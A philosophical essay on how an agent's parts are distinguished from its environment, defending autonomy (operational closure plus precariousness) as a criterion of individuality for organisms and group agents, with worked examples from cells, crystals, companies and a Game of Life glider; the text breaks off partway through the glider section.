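# How an agent's parts are told apart from its environment: autonomy and commitment as criteria of individuality

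## Why an agent needs a boundary of its own

Philosophers of biology, action and social groups all face the problem of individuating agents, which means determining which things are parts of an agent and which belong to its environment. An agent, in the broad sense used here, is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, within an environment. People and dogs are agents, bacteria probably are, and many philosophers hold that some companies and universities are too.

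An agent depends on things that are not parts of it, so something more than dependence must distinguish its parts from what it merely needs. A fox that stops eating dies, but the rabbits in the next field are not parts of the fox. Similarly, a bakery closes if it loses all its customers, yet few people would count them among its parts, along with the ovens and the bakers. The autonomous individuation account holds that an agent's parts are the processes that keep one another going and would run down without one another. This account comes from enactive philosophy of biology, which explains agency and mind through the way living things maintain themselves. Its main rivals, at least for groups, use commitment as the criterion instead. For Carol Rovane, this is a commitment to rational unity, and for Raimo Tuomela, it is a commitment to the aims that members jointly accept as the group's.

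### What an agent is

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), based the definition above on what existing definitions in robotics and cognitive science had in common. Most of those definitions used words like "perceive", "act" and "goal", which themselves need explaining. One, from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, but does not specify who does the viewing.

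The common core contains three criteria. Individuality means that the system is distinct from its environment. A gas in a flask fails this criterion because only the flask keeps it in one place. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten benefits, but the cat did the warming. Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard of the system's own. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person's body but is not an action, because it serves none of the person's goals. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three criteria because it builds and repairs itself, drives its own swimming, and stays alive by doing so. Planets do not meet the third, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran (2025) restates this difference in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, writing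 that in agents norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

The three authors had the most trouble with asymmetry. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but the wind does nearly all the work for a gliding bird. They also considered statistical measures of influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move through the air in much the same way. They settled on looking at which side changes the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Under a set of conditions Q, each changes depending on both, so that dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). These equations treat the agent and the environment alike, but for some period the agent's state also changes one of the conditions, p, so that Δp = H(S). The diver's leg muscles do this at the cliff edge, where a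 small push takes the diver from solid ground into free fall.

The equations use separate letters for the agent, S, and the environment, E, so whoever writes them has already distinguished the two. Nothing in the mathematics determines where S ends. Individuality therefore comes before the other two criteria, and it is the only one at issue here. Barandiaran and colleagues also put it first, because without an individual there is nothing to which asymmetry or norms could belong. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, reached a similar view from the mathematical side. Unless we can identify the same entity from one moment to the next, we cannot attribute a series of actions to it, and so cannot discover that it pursues anything. Being an individual is not enough for agency, however. Soap bubbles meet Biehl's condition for an entity, which is roughly that each part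 makes the other parts more probable, but nobody considers them agents.

### Why an observer's line is not enough

A person who works at a desk in an office can treat the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp as a workplace, and for that person this is a perfectly good way to divide the room. But no force or process among these five things holds them together or separates them from the rest of the office. The person could enlarge the workplace by counting the chair as part of it, without changing anything in the room.

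In *The Enactive Approach* (2014), Di Paolo and Thompson point out that researchers typically single out particles, rivers, communities and galaxies by convention, for reasons that include convenience, habits of perception and the timescale that interests them. This works for a river, but it is a problem for an agent if being an agent is a fact about the thing itself. A fox hunts whether or not a zoologist is watching, so whatever makes it one hunter can't depend on the zoologist. Organisms have something like this observer-independent boundary. For example, a living cell produces and repairs the membrane that encloses it, whether or not anyone studies it.

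Some cases fall between the desk and the cell because something physical ties their parts together, such as gravity in a planetary system or the hooks and linkages in a clock. Barandiaran and colleagues do not think that physical ties are enough to give a system a boundary of its own, since what belongs to the clock as a clock depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. They make the same objection about robots, which people tend to call agents because the chassis moves as one piece and the machine as a whole does something its designer finds useful.

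They also make a more general regress argument. If an agent is a distinct thing only because an observer distinguishes it, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs a second observer, who needs a third, and the explanation is never complete. In support, they cite a 1968 essay by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artifact's identity depends on the people who remember and use it, while a living being has an identity of its own.

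The regress argument is sound, but it establishes only that some agents must draw their own boundaries. If human beings are individuals in their own right, they can give identity to clocks, and perhaps to clubs and companies as well, and the regress ends with them. Extending the conclusion to all agents requires the other premise, that agency never depends on an observer's judgment. A philosopher who thinks that groups exist through what their members accept may well reject that premise for groups. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow, in a footnote, that an agent with a self-made boundary may owe its development to a whole community of other agents. Their claim concerns what distinguishes the agent once it has developed.

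### Why matter cannot fix the boundary

Even a small rock has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. If you kick it, the whole rock moves and the ground underneath stays put. Could an agent's boundary also be the limit of a piece of matter that holds together?

*The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (Christensen and Bickhard, 2002) contrasts how rocks and cells hold together. A stable lattice of molecules makes a rock a single object, and the lattice outlasts the process that formed it, such as the cooling of magma. A chipped rock does no work to repair itself, and a rock split at an arbitrary point becomes two smaller rocks that hold together in the same way. A cell holds together only because it keeps taking in energy and using some of it for repairs. Cutting a cell at an arbitrary point usually destroys it, because the processes that held it together stop. Christensen and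 Bickhard extend this description of the cell to multicellular organisms, and also to species and cities, which have no lattice.

The matter in a cell does not stay there. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas explained to his wife how this makes an organism's identity different from a particle's. A particle remains the same particle as long as an unbroken path through space and time connects its earlier and later positions. An organism stays the same only by exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it ceases to exist if the exchange ends. If someone listed every atom in a fox and tracked them all for ten years, the trail would lead to soil, air, water and other animals, so even a correct record of the atoms would not help anyone find the fox.

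Jonas held that an organism is, at every moment, the form of some particular collection of matter, and he thought philosophers often made the mistake of treating the form as something that could exist without any. In a 1966 book, he called this double relation "needful freedom" because the organism is free of any given portion of matter but always needs some. *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (Marcos, 2023) sets out objections to applying the word "freedom" to organisms at all, and also notes that Jonas left out reproduction. The argument about boundaries doesn't need the word, only the observation that an organism persists while its matter is replaced.

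Metaphysicians usually approach the question of how an organism goes on existing through a puzzle that David Lewis formulated: how can the same thing change the properties it has in itself? Meincke (2018), in *The Disappearance of Change*, illustrates it with a hyacinth that was little and green a few days ago and is big and blooming today. One school holds that the hyacinth consists of temporal parts, a green one and a blooming one, neither of which changes. Another holds that a single hyacinth timelessly has properties tied to dates, green-on-Monday and blooming-on-Friday. Meincke objects that both schools save the hyacinth's identity by removing the change. She argues that there would be no hyacinth without photosynthesis, growth and the transport of nutrients from the soil, so change is part of what makes it the same plant from week to week. In her view, things that persist are stabilised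 processes, which last as long as the stabilisation can continue. How this stabilisation works differs from one kind of process to another, and is for scientists to find out.

Meincke applies this claim to everything that exists, including rocks, but one can accept her account of the hyacinth without accepting that much larger thesis. The narrower claim about agents is hard to reject, but knowing how long a process lasts doesn't tell us how far it extends in space. Meincke (2018), writing on biological autonomy, describes the identity of such processes through time as lacking sharp boundaries. If their beginnings and ends are blurred, their edges in space may be blurred too, and there may be no exact line around an agent.

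### Groups

Skin and membranes give a fair idea of where an organism's boundary lies, but groups have no comparable physical boundary. A company's staff go home at night, its machines may stand on three continents, and pushing one part does not move the rest. Yet the definition of agency does not exclude groups. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes that make up an agent to be chemical reactions, patterns of activity in a brain, or social habits.

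Not every set of people who act together is a further agent. When four friends arrange to have dinner, each of them intends that they eat together, and this shared intention is more than four separate plans to eat. Still, the four friends do everything that gets done. A group of this kind is a mere collective, and reading groups and couples are usually others. A group agent is a group some of whose actions are its own, in addition to what its members do. Corporations, political parties and universities are the standard candidates. (Talk of what "the market" wants is different again, a figure of speech that sums up what many separate people do.)

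Two facts make the idea of a group agent plausible. Most of a company's workforce can strike against what the company is doing, which would make little sense if the company's aims were simply theirs. Companies also outlive their people, as Apple did when Steve Jobs died. Neither fact is conclusive, because a strike might only show that the managers' aims differ from the workers', and a reading group can also replace its members one at a time over twenty years without obviously being an agent.

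The distinction between a group agent and a mere collective matters most when something goes wrong. If some friends rob a warehouse together, a court can work out what each of them did, and once it has dealt with each of them, nobody is left to hold responsible. If anyone acted under pressure, the pressure came from another person in the group. Now suppose that a chemical company pollutes a river for thirty years under a succession of managers. Punishing the current managers may be right, but if the company is an agent, the source of the harm may lie in its targets and procedures, which will remain when the managers are replaced. The remedy then is to reorganise the company or change its incentives, and some employees may deserve more lenient treatment because the structure left them little choice. Treating a mere collective as an agent lets its members shift blame onto the group, while treating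 a group agent as a mere collective leaves the cause of the harm in place. Reorganising a company also requires some idea of what belongs to it, including whether the contractors who drive its tankers or the bank that lends it money are part of it.

An account of an agent's boundary must therefore meet three conditions. The boundary must not depend on an observer, as the desk's does, if the fox's is to be any different. It must allow for the replacement of parts, because a line drawn around this year's atoms or staff will soon enclose something other than the agent. And it must separate the agent's parts from the outside supports it cannot do without. A rock's cohesion meets the first condition but not the second. Jonas and Meincke help with the second, but the third needs something more, particularly for agents that have no membrane. Di Paolo and Thompson offer a clue with the example of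 plants, which need sunlight to photosynthesise, although the sun does not depend on them. The bakery is a harder case because it and its customers depend on each other, since it feeds the people who keep it in business.

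## Autonomy defined: processes that sustain one another and would otherwise stop

Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if its processes keep one another going and would stop without this support. They do not mean that the system has free choice or is self-sufficient. They use plants and the sun as an example in their definition.

### From self-producing cells to autonomous systems

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to say what living things have in common without listing features such as growth or naming particular molecules. They proposed autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-producing. *Patterns of Life* (Varela 1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components, where the components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a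 bacterium, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting.

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the idea with a computer simulation. Substrate particles and a few catalysts move at random on a flat grid. The catalysts turn substrates into a third kind of particle, which can link into chains and eventually decays. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring. Substrates pass through the ring easily, but linking particles rarely do and catalysts never do. Loose linking particles therefore collect inside, and when a piece of the ring decays, one of them can fill the gap. The ring lasts because it holds in the particles that repair it. Varela also reported that the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi's group had come close to a real version, using tiny droplets in which a reaction in the watery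 core produces the droplet's soapy coating.

Varela left reproduction out of the definition. He argued that only an existing individual can reproduce, so individuality has to come first in the explanation. This seems right for the question of boundaries, since a mule is sterile but as distinct from its environment as a horse is.

Several other theorists defined life by some kind of circular production. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) groups autopoiesis with Robert Rosen's theory that a living system's working components all come from other components of the system, with Stuart Kauffman's self-sustaining networks of reactions, and with Montévil and Mossio's later theory about constraints.

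Autopoiesis fits cells well, but it is too narrow for a general account of individuals because it requires a system to make its own components. Varela wanted to include nervous systems and immune systems, so in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979, reissued 2025) he proposed the wider notion of autonomy. According to Evan Thompson's summary in a blog post on the enactive approach, Varela saw an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another for their generation and together make up a unit. Varela hinted that conversations might qualify. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, describe the step from autopoiesis to autonomy as an abstraction that drops the particular material and keeps the requirement that the processes depend on each other to continue. For example, a flock of starlings is not autopoietic, because it does not produce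 starlings, but it could still be autonomous. Without this abstraction, the account could not apply to companies or universities.

Varela's formal 1979 definition equated autonomy with operational closure, the circular arrangement of the processes. Di Paolo and his colleagues later added precariousness, meaning that each process tends to stop without the others. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) quotes a 2010 definition that combines the two. Di Paolo and Thompson's 2014 chapter explains each in detail.

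### How to find a closed network

Di Paolo and Thompson explain operational closure through a procedure that a scientist could follow. The scientist first chooses some processes to observe, which can be anything that goes on over time, such as a chemical reaction, the circulation of blood or the regulation of a room's temperature. She then interferes with each process in turn and records what happens to the others.

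Suppose she begins with the temperature in her laboratory. If she turns the thermostat up, the room settles at a higher temperature, but regulation continues. This is a contextual effect, which alters a process without ending it. If she unplugs the air conditioning, regulation stops, so the running of the air conditioning is an enabling condition of temperature regulation. For every enabling condition she finds, she draws an arrow from the process she interfered with to the process that stopped. She draws no arrows for contextual effects, however large.

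Once she has a map of arrows, she looks for a set of processes in which each member has at least one arrow coming from another member and at least one going to another member. Such a set is operationally closed. The name can mislead, because only the circle of support is closed, and the set may still depend on any number of things outside it.

An arrow from A to B means that B requires A, not that A guarantees B. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (Hirota, Saigo and Taguchi, 2023) gives the example of a seed, which is necessary for a sprout but also needs soil, water and warmth to produce one.

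Arrows also hold only in particular circumstances. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2024) points out that a cell cannot make proteins without ribosomes, the structures that assemble them, whereas a chemist can join the same building blocks in a laboratory without ribosomes. Stockpiles can also hide an arrow. If a molecule is stable and plentiful in the system, the reaction that produces it can stop without any immediate visible effect on the reactions that use it. A scientist who stops observing too early will miss the arrow, so the test requires some idea of how long to wait.

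The arrows show what sustains a process now, not its history. For example, a fox would not exist if its mother had not carried it, but the pregnancy ended long ago and the fox is still alive. Brown and Vittadello's version includes this restriction by using only direct enabling relations, in which the two processes overlap in time and place and physically interact. If a tree drops a seed that sprouts only after the next rain, the tree enables the new plant indirectly, so they draw no arrow between them.

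Di Paolo and Thompson argue that the scientist's choice of which processes to study does not make autonomy depend on the observer, because she does not decide which of those processes stop when she interferes with another. She may later discover more members of a closed network, but she cannot remove the existing circle of dependence by redescribing it.

### Which processes belong to a cell

A very simplified cell has three processes: the membrane contains the catalysts, the contained chemicals react, and these reactions feed the production of components that repair the membrane. If containment fails, the catalysts drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop, so does the production of repair components, and without them the membrane eventually breaks down.

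A scientist might observe three other things around this loop: a supply of nutrients from outside, the release of waste heat, and a slight warming of the dish that holds the cell. The table applies the test to all six.

| Process | Does it stop if some process in the loop stops? | Does some process in the loop stop if it stops? | Part of the cell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment by the membrane | Yes, without repair components | Yes, the reactions | Yes |
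| Reactions inside the cell | Yes, without containment | Yes, the production of repair components | Yes |
| Production of repair components | Yes, without the reactions | Yes, containment | Yes |
| Supply of nutrients | No | Yes, the reactions | No |
| Release of waste heat | Yes, without the reactions | No | No |
| Slight warming of the dish | No | No, the reactions only slow down | No |

The cell needs the nutrient supply as much as it needs its membrane, but the supply is not part of the cell because nothing in the loop sustains it. Waste heat is not part of the cell either, because the cell produces it without depending on it. For the same reason, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, leave waste processes out of the closed network of a computer-simulated individual.

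The table simplifies the role of temperature. A change of a few degrees only alters the speed of the reactions, but boiling or deep-freezing the dish would end them, so a moderate temperature is an enabling condition. It still falls outside the loop, as the nutrients do, because the cell does nothing to keep the room at a moderate temperature.

The distinction between stopping a process and altering it is harder to apply inside the loop. Di Paolo and Thompson write that, without a membrane, the reactions would proceed at a very different rate or not at all. Their definition allows an arrow from the membrane to the reactions only if the reactions would stop without it, since a change of rate is a contextual effect. The loop therefore exists only if the reactions fade out once the catalysts have dispersed, which is plausible for a cell in a large volume of water but less so for one in a droplet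 hardly bigger than itself.

Real cells also actively bring in nutrients. Brown and Vittadello first draw a minimal cell in which nutrients drift in, with an arrow from the drifting to the reactions but none back. They then draw a more realistic cell that builds transport proteins into its membrane to bring nutrients inside. This transport depends on the membrane and on the reactions that make the proteins, and the reactions depend on the transport, so the transport is part of the loop, but the sugar in the water still is not. By the same reasoning, hunting and digesting are parts of the fox, but the rabbits are not.

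On this account, a cell's boundary is the division between processes that belong to the closed network and processes that do not. The membrane is one of the cell's parts and does not by itself determine where the cell ends. It looks like the boundary because it happens to enclose the other processes and enables many of them. Since the account does not define the boundary by a membrane, it can also apply to groups, which have none.

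### The condition as a graph

The processes under study can be represented as a directed graph, which is a collection of points joined by arrows. Let V be the set of processes and E the set of arrows, where (p, q) is in E when stopping p stops q. A non-empty set S of processes from V is operationally closed if, for every p in S, there are members q and r of S, other than p, such that (q, p) and (p, r) are both in E. The processes q and r may be the same, as when two processes support each other. Hirota and colleagues read Di Paolo and Thompson's definition this way, and Brown and Vittadello use nearly the same condition.

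M stands for containment by the membrane, R for the reactions, C for the production of repair components, N for the nutrient supply and H for waste heat. The arrows are (M, R), (R, C), (C, M), (N, R) and (R, H). We find the closed set by removing every process that lacks an incoming or an outgoing arrow, and repeating this until there are none left to remove, since removing one process may leave another without an arrow. We first remove N, which has no incoming arrow, and H, which has no outgoing arrow. M, R and C remain because each still has both.

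Brown and Vittadello prove that every finite closed network contains a loop. If you start at any process in the network and keep following arrows backwards, you can always take another step, because every process has an arrow coming in. Since there are only finitely many processes, you must eventually return to one you have already visited, and the steps in between form a loop.

The proof does not show that every member is on a loop, or that all the loops belong together. For example, in a tree with mistletoe growing on it, the tree's leaves make sugar for its roots (A), and the roots take up water for the leaves (B). The mistletoe's sucker draws water from the tree (C), and the mistletoe's leaves feed the sucker (D). A and B enable each other, as do C and D. B also enables C, because the sucker has nothing to draw if the tree's roots stop working. Suppose the tree gets nothing it needs in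 return.

A and B form a closed set, and so do C and D. But all four together also meet the definition, which requires only that each process have an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member. If we add the flow of water from the roots to the sucker as a fifth process, the set still meets the definition, although that process is on no loop. Brown and Vittadello prove more generally that a network meets the condition exactly when each of its processes is either on a loop or on a one-way path from one loop to another.

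A stronger condition would require that every process in the set be reachable from every other by following arrows within the set. The arrow from B to C leads from the tree to the mistletoe, but no path leads back. The four processes together therefore fail this condition, though the tree and the mistletoe each meet it separately.

The choice between the two conditions affects how many individuals there are. With the weaker one, the map of the tree and mistletoe contains three closed sets, and we need a further rule to choose among them. If we take the largest, the parasite and its host are one individual. Taking the smallest separates them correctly in this example, but only because each plant has just one loop. Brown and Vittadello show that a closed network with no smaller closed network inside it is always a single loop, so a real tree, which has thousands of interlocking loops, would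 be counted as thousands of individuals. They use the smallest networks to study self-organisation, where this is not a problem.

The largest sets that meet the stronger condition give a better count of individuals, because two of them can never overlap. If they shared a process, every member of one could reach every member of the other through it, and the two would be a single larger set. On any given map, each process therefore belongs to at most one individual, and the tree and its mistletoe count as two individuals.

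This analysis concerns the wording of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. Their chapter does not discuss such a case, and they may well have intended something like the stronger condition. They describe an autonomous system as self-enabling, and Varela's earlier definition required the processes to depend on each other, whereas the tree's processes and the mistletoe's are not mutually dependent. The weaker wording even counts two unconnected loops as one system. Brown and Vittadello exclude these by requiring a system's processes to interact, so that a tree in the Amazon and an earthworm in Melbourne do not count as one system. But a one-way interaction, such as the mistletoe's with the tree, satisfies that requirement.

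Hirota and colleagues express closure in another branch of mathematics, category theory, which describes things by the arrows between them. They model an autonomous self as a monoid, which has a single object and any number of arrows from that object back to itself. Some of these arrows pass through the environment. This neatly represents something that stays the same through constant exchange. It is less useful for finding a boundary, because a monoid has one object by definition, so using one to model a self already assumes that there is a single self.

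### Precariousness

Di Paolo and Thompson call a process in a closed network precarious if it stops without the network's support, whatever outside support remains. They don't mean that it eventually wears out, as all material things do. To test whether a process p in a closed set S is precarious, one would stop every other process in S, let the surroundings carry on, and see whether p stops too.

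Di Paolo and Thompson argue that closure guarantees this condition only if the scientist has found every enabling relation, which she rarely has. Closure seems to guarantee it because every member of a closed set has an arrow coming from another member, and an arrow means that the process it points to stops without the other. Some processes also have more than one source of support, and several arrows into a process may mean that it needs all of them or that some of them would be enough.

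The cell shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Suppose an experimenter adds a steady supply of lipids to the dish, and these fatty molecules fill gaps in the membrane. If the supply is only enough to delay the damage, the membrane will still fail when the cell's own processes stop, so it remains precarious. Organisms constantly get such outside help, which does not disqualify them under the definition.

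Suppose now that the outside supply is large enough to keep the membrane whole without the cell's help. When the scientist stops the production of repair components, the membrane stays whole. On a strict reading of "enabling condition", the arrow from C to M has disappeared and the loop is broken, so we can say that something has changed without appealing to precariousness. On Di Paolo and Thompson's looser reading, C and the outside supply are alternative supports, and both still have arrows to M. The loop remains, and the membrane fails only the second condition, because it would survive without the cell.

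Even on the strict reading, precariousness is a separate condition from closure, because a closed network can include something that would persist without the network. Suppose the reactions in a working cell put the membrane under pressure, so that it bursts when internal repair stops, despite the lipids in the dish. The scientist finds the arrow from C to M in the usual way. But if she stops everything in the cell at once, the pressure disappears too, and the outside lipids can easily maintain the empty sac that remains. Interfering with one process at a time therefore shows a closed loop, even though the membrane could survive the removal of the whole network. The results differ because enabling relations hold only in given circumstances, and removing the network changes those circumstances.

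Di Paolo and Thompson do not say what follows for the other processes when one process in a network fails the test. The whole network may then fail to be autonomous, or we may need to remove that process and check whether the rest still form a closed set. Both readings give the same result for the three-process cell, since R and C form no loop without M. In a larger network the second reading seems better, because it would be odd for a dog to stop being an individual if an outside source could keep one of its thousands of processes running without the others.

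Hirota and colleagues instead call a system precarious if the failure of any enabling relation would destroy the whole system. This condition is much more demanding. A person who donates a kidney loses a source of support for many bodily processes but survives because the other kidney takes over. Di Paolo and Thompson's definition allows for such backups within the network, since it requires only that a process stop when it loses all of the network's support.

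However, each of the four processes in the mistletoe case stops when the other three do, so the tree and its parasite together also pass the test of precariousness. Only the stronger reading of closure is left to exclude them.

### Crystals and candles

Enactive philosophers often use a crystal as an example of closure without precariousness. In a grain of salt, each charged particle helps hold its neighbours in place and is held in place by them. Di Paolo and Thompson's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change according to simple rules. Once the grid stops changing, each square stays as it is because the others do. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Randall Beer's finding that even a motionless block of four squares in one such grid meets Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis.

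A salt crystal forms as brine evaporates, and it can then sit in a dry jar for centuries. Like Christensen and Bickhard's rock, it outlasts the process that formed it. The precariousness criterion excludes it because it doesn't need that process to persist. In a cell, by contrast, each process keeps another from declining.

This is convincing if the processes in question are those of growth. It is less clear if they are the ones that made the crystal look closed, in which neighbouring particles hold each other in place. If a particle's neighbours are removed, perhaps by dropping the salt into water, it does not stay where it was, so by the letter of the definition its staying put is precarious. To exclude the crystal, Di Paolo and Thompson need a point they make a little later, that the processes of an autonomous system tend to stop and the system has to work against this constantly. A salt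 crystal has no such tendency to work against. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, have since divided precariousness into three kinds of fragility, one of which is thermodynamic, and the crystal is a good reason for doing so.

A candle flame meets both conditions on any reading. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces heat. If any of these processes stops, the others stop almost at once. Brown and Vittadello list candles, tornadoes and the water cycle among lifeless systems whose processes form closed loops. They add that such systems do not necessarily achieve the closure of constraints that Montévil and Mossio describe.

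Autonomy in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense is not the same as life, and it is not enough for agency. An enactive philosopher can accept the flame as an individual and deny that it is an agent. Stapleton and Froese take this position on simple swarms, which may well be autonomous but lack adaptivity, the ability to detect changes that threaten the system and act to counter them. In their view, a swarm either follows the rules that produce swarming or stops being a swarm, and it cannot act to improve its chances of continuing. Similarly, a candle flame in a draught cannot act to keep itself from going out.

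### Does the definition need precariousness?

Di Paolo and Thompson include precariousness in their definition of autonomy. They argue that without it, closure is too easy to achieve, and the concept loses much of what people associate with autonomy, such as spontaneity and having one's own purposes. A system whose parts are all running down has to obtain energy and materials from outside to last. It therefore has its own reasons to be active, and some events are good or bad for it.

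The autonomous individuation account also has a looser version, meant for group agents, that relies mainly on closure. In this version, it does not matter much whether a crystal is a self-individuating system, because individuality is only one of three criteria of agency. A crystal fails the other two, since it does not act on its surroundings and has no goals or norms to meet. Agents are still precarious, as organisms and companies collapse if they stop maintaining themselves, but the definition of individuality could omit precariousness.

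There is a good case for the relaxed version if the only purpose is to sort agents from other things. Di Paolo and Thompson already need the other criteria to exclude the candle, and those criteria can also exclude the crystal. If two definitions give the same list of agents, the shorter one is preferable, other things being equal.

But the relaxed version still depends on precariousness. On the enactive view, a system has norms because it could fail to continue. In Varela's example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, the sugar is significant only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to keep going. He traced all such significance to breakdowns that the organism has to compensate for. A crystal has no norms, on this view, because nothing in it needs to be maintained, so the normativity criterion relies on precariousness to exclude it. A philosopher could avoid this with a different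 theory of norms, but would have to supply that theory.

The two versions can also give different answers about what is part of an agent. Suppose a company rents an office and pays a night guard. The guard's work keeps the office safe to use, the office keeps the business going, and the business pays the guard. If the company stopped paying but stayed in the building, the guarding would stop, because the lease makes the tenant responsible for it. If the company vanished, the landlord would take the building back and keep the guard on. Guarding is therefore in a closed loop with the company's other processes, but it isn't precarious, for the same reason the membrane under pressure wasn't. It counts as part of the company if closure is the only requirement, but not if precariousness is required too.

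It is hard to say which verdict is better. It seems natural that a service that would carry on unchanged without the company should not count as part of it. But the same reasoning would exclude any department that a competitor was ready to take over unchanged, and a firm's accounts department surely does not stop being part of the firm when a rival becomes interested in it. The answer may depend on whether the guarding after the takeover is the same process or a new one of the same kind, and the definition gives no rule for deciding that. The issue seldom arises for organisms, because hardly any of an animal's processes could continue without the animal, but it arises constantly for groups, whose parts are much easier to detach.

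On balance, Di Paolo and Thompson have the better case for keeping precariousness in the definition. Self-individuation means that a system makes and maintains its own distinctness, and a finished crystal does nothing to maintain its own. If closure alone were enough for autonomy, the account would lose the contrast between a rock and a cell that made it attractive.

### Precariousness and functional description

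Di Paolo and Thompson conclude from precariousness that functional terms can't fully capture autonomy. Functionalists hold that what matters about a mind, or any part of it, is what causes it and what it causes, and that any material will do if it can fill that role. Autonomy may look like an ideal subject for a functionalist, since the account applies whether the processes are chemical or social.

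They argue that precariousness is the fact that no property with a functional role, such as a membrane's containing things or a catalyst's speeding up reactions, will last without the network. Precariousness is not itself a positive property with such a role. A functionalist can try to represent it by adding a rule of decay, so that the membrane in a model loses a certain fraction of its material each minute. But in a real autonomous system, whatever makes the decay follow that rule would also depend on the network and be running down. Every functional substitute for precariousness therefore relies on conditions that the description assumes are stable.

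In the 1974 computer simulation, pieces of the ring decay because a rule in the program makes them. If every simulated ring dissolved, the computer would keep running and could apply the same rule to another ring. Di Paolo and Thompson do not object to such models. They describe work by Matthew Egbert and colleagues, who modelled a bacterium's metabolism as a cycle of reactions that sustain one another and let the state of this cycle influence how the bacterium swims. The simulated bacteria moved towards food and away from substances that interfere with metabolism, and they stopped seeking food when they had plenty, as some real bacteria do. Di Paolo and Thompson consider this a good model of certain aspects of autonomy, but not itself an autonomous system. They think that a full model may have to be a material system whose own processes are precarious.

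Varela had taken a similar view, predicting that all functionalist approaches to life would fail and that simulations could be no more than an aid. The formal work on closure gives his view some support, since closure has proved much easier to formalise than precariousness. Brown and Vittadello's graphs capture loops of enabling relations exactly, but they do not separate the living from the non-living. Hirota and colleagues admit that anything with a recursive structure can be a monoid, and leave it to future studies to represent what distinguishes living systems.

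Still, the argument establishes less than Di Paolo and Thompson want. It is a good argument that simulating an autonomous system does not create one, but it does not show that precariousness cannot be defined in functional terms. They themselves define it by which processes stop when others do, without mentioning any particular material. A functionalist could adopt that definition and add that whatever carries out the process must also depend on the network. This would be an unusual functionalism, because it would restrict how a system can be built and give up the idea that any material will do so long as it plays the right role. But a functionalist can still state this restriction. It also applies to companies, whose processes count as precarious only if the people and machines that carry them out would stop doing so without the company.

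## A boundary computed in full: the glider in the Game of Life

Nobody has a complete map of which processes enable which in a living cell, so researchers cannot fully apply the test for a closed network to a cell. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, chose a simpler case, the glider, which is a small moving pattern in a simulated world called the Game of Life. He and his colleagues have listed every process in a glider, worked out which belong to the closed network, and counted the surroundings in which the network breaks down.

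### The grid and its rule

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. Researchers usually call the squares cells, which is confusing when the subject is biology. Every square has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the squares update at the same moment. An off square turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. An on square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

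Some patterns persist under this rule. A two-by-two block of on squares never changes, because each of the four has three neighbours that are on. A row of three, called a blinker, alternates between horizontal and vertical. The glider has five on squares, marked # below, and it moves.

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
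# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the glider returns to its original shape, one square further down and one to the right. At each step three of the five on squares stay on, two turn off, and two off squares turn on. The glider therefore keeps its form while the squares that make it up change, as Jonas said of organisms and their matter.

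Gliders are not part of Conway's rule. They form by themselves on randomly filled grids, last for a while and fall apart. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer explained changes in their density over time in terms of the processes that create, preserve and destroy them. A single extra on square can destroy a glider. Suppose the square two places to the left of the topmost on square is also on at the start of the sequence above. One of the two squares that would otherwise turn on now has four on neighbours, so it stays off. Within three steps the glider has become a motionless ring of six on squares.

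This makes the glider unusual among models of living things. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, point out that computer models of cells generally take the cell's existence for granted and leave the modeller to decide when it dies. In one model of *E. coli*, for example, a bacterium dies when a hole in its membrane exceeds a set size. The glider needs no such threshold, because the rule that keeps it going also breaks it up.

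Beer had to decide where the glider ends. He counts the off squares that touch an on square as its boundary layer, which gives a glider 22 squares, five on and 17 off. He includes this layer because nothing beyond it can affect an on square in a single step, so all outside influence has to pass through it, much as it passes through a cell's membrane.

### Tracing the network

In Beer's scheme, a process is what happens to one square in one step, together with the states of the three-by-three block centered on it, which determine the result. The nine squares are like the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and the new state of the middle square is the product. The middle square can turn on, turn off, stay on or stay off, so there are four kinds of process. One process enables a second if the product of the first is one of the second's nine ingredients at the next step.

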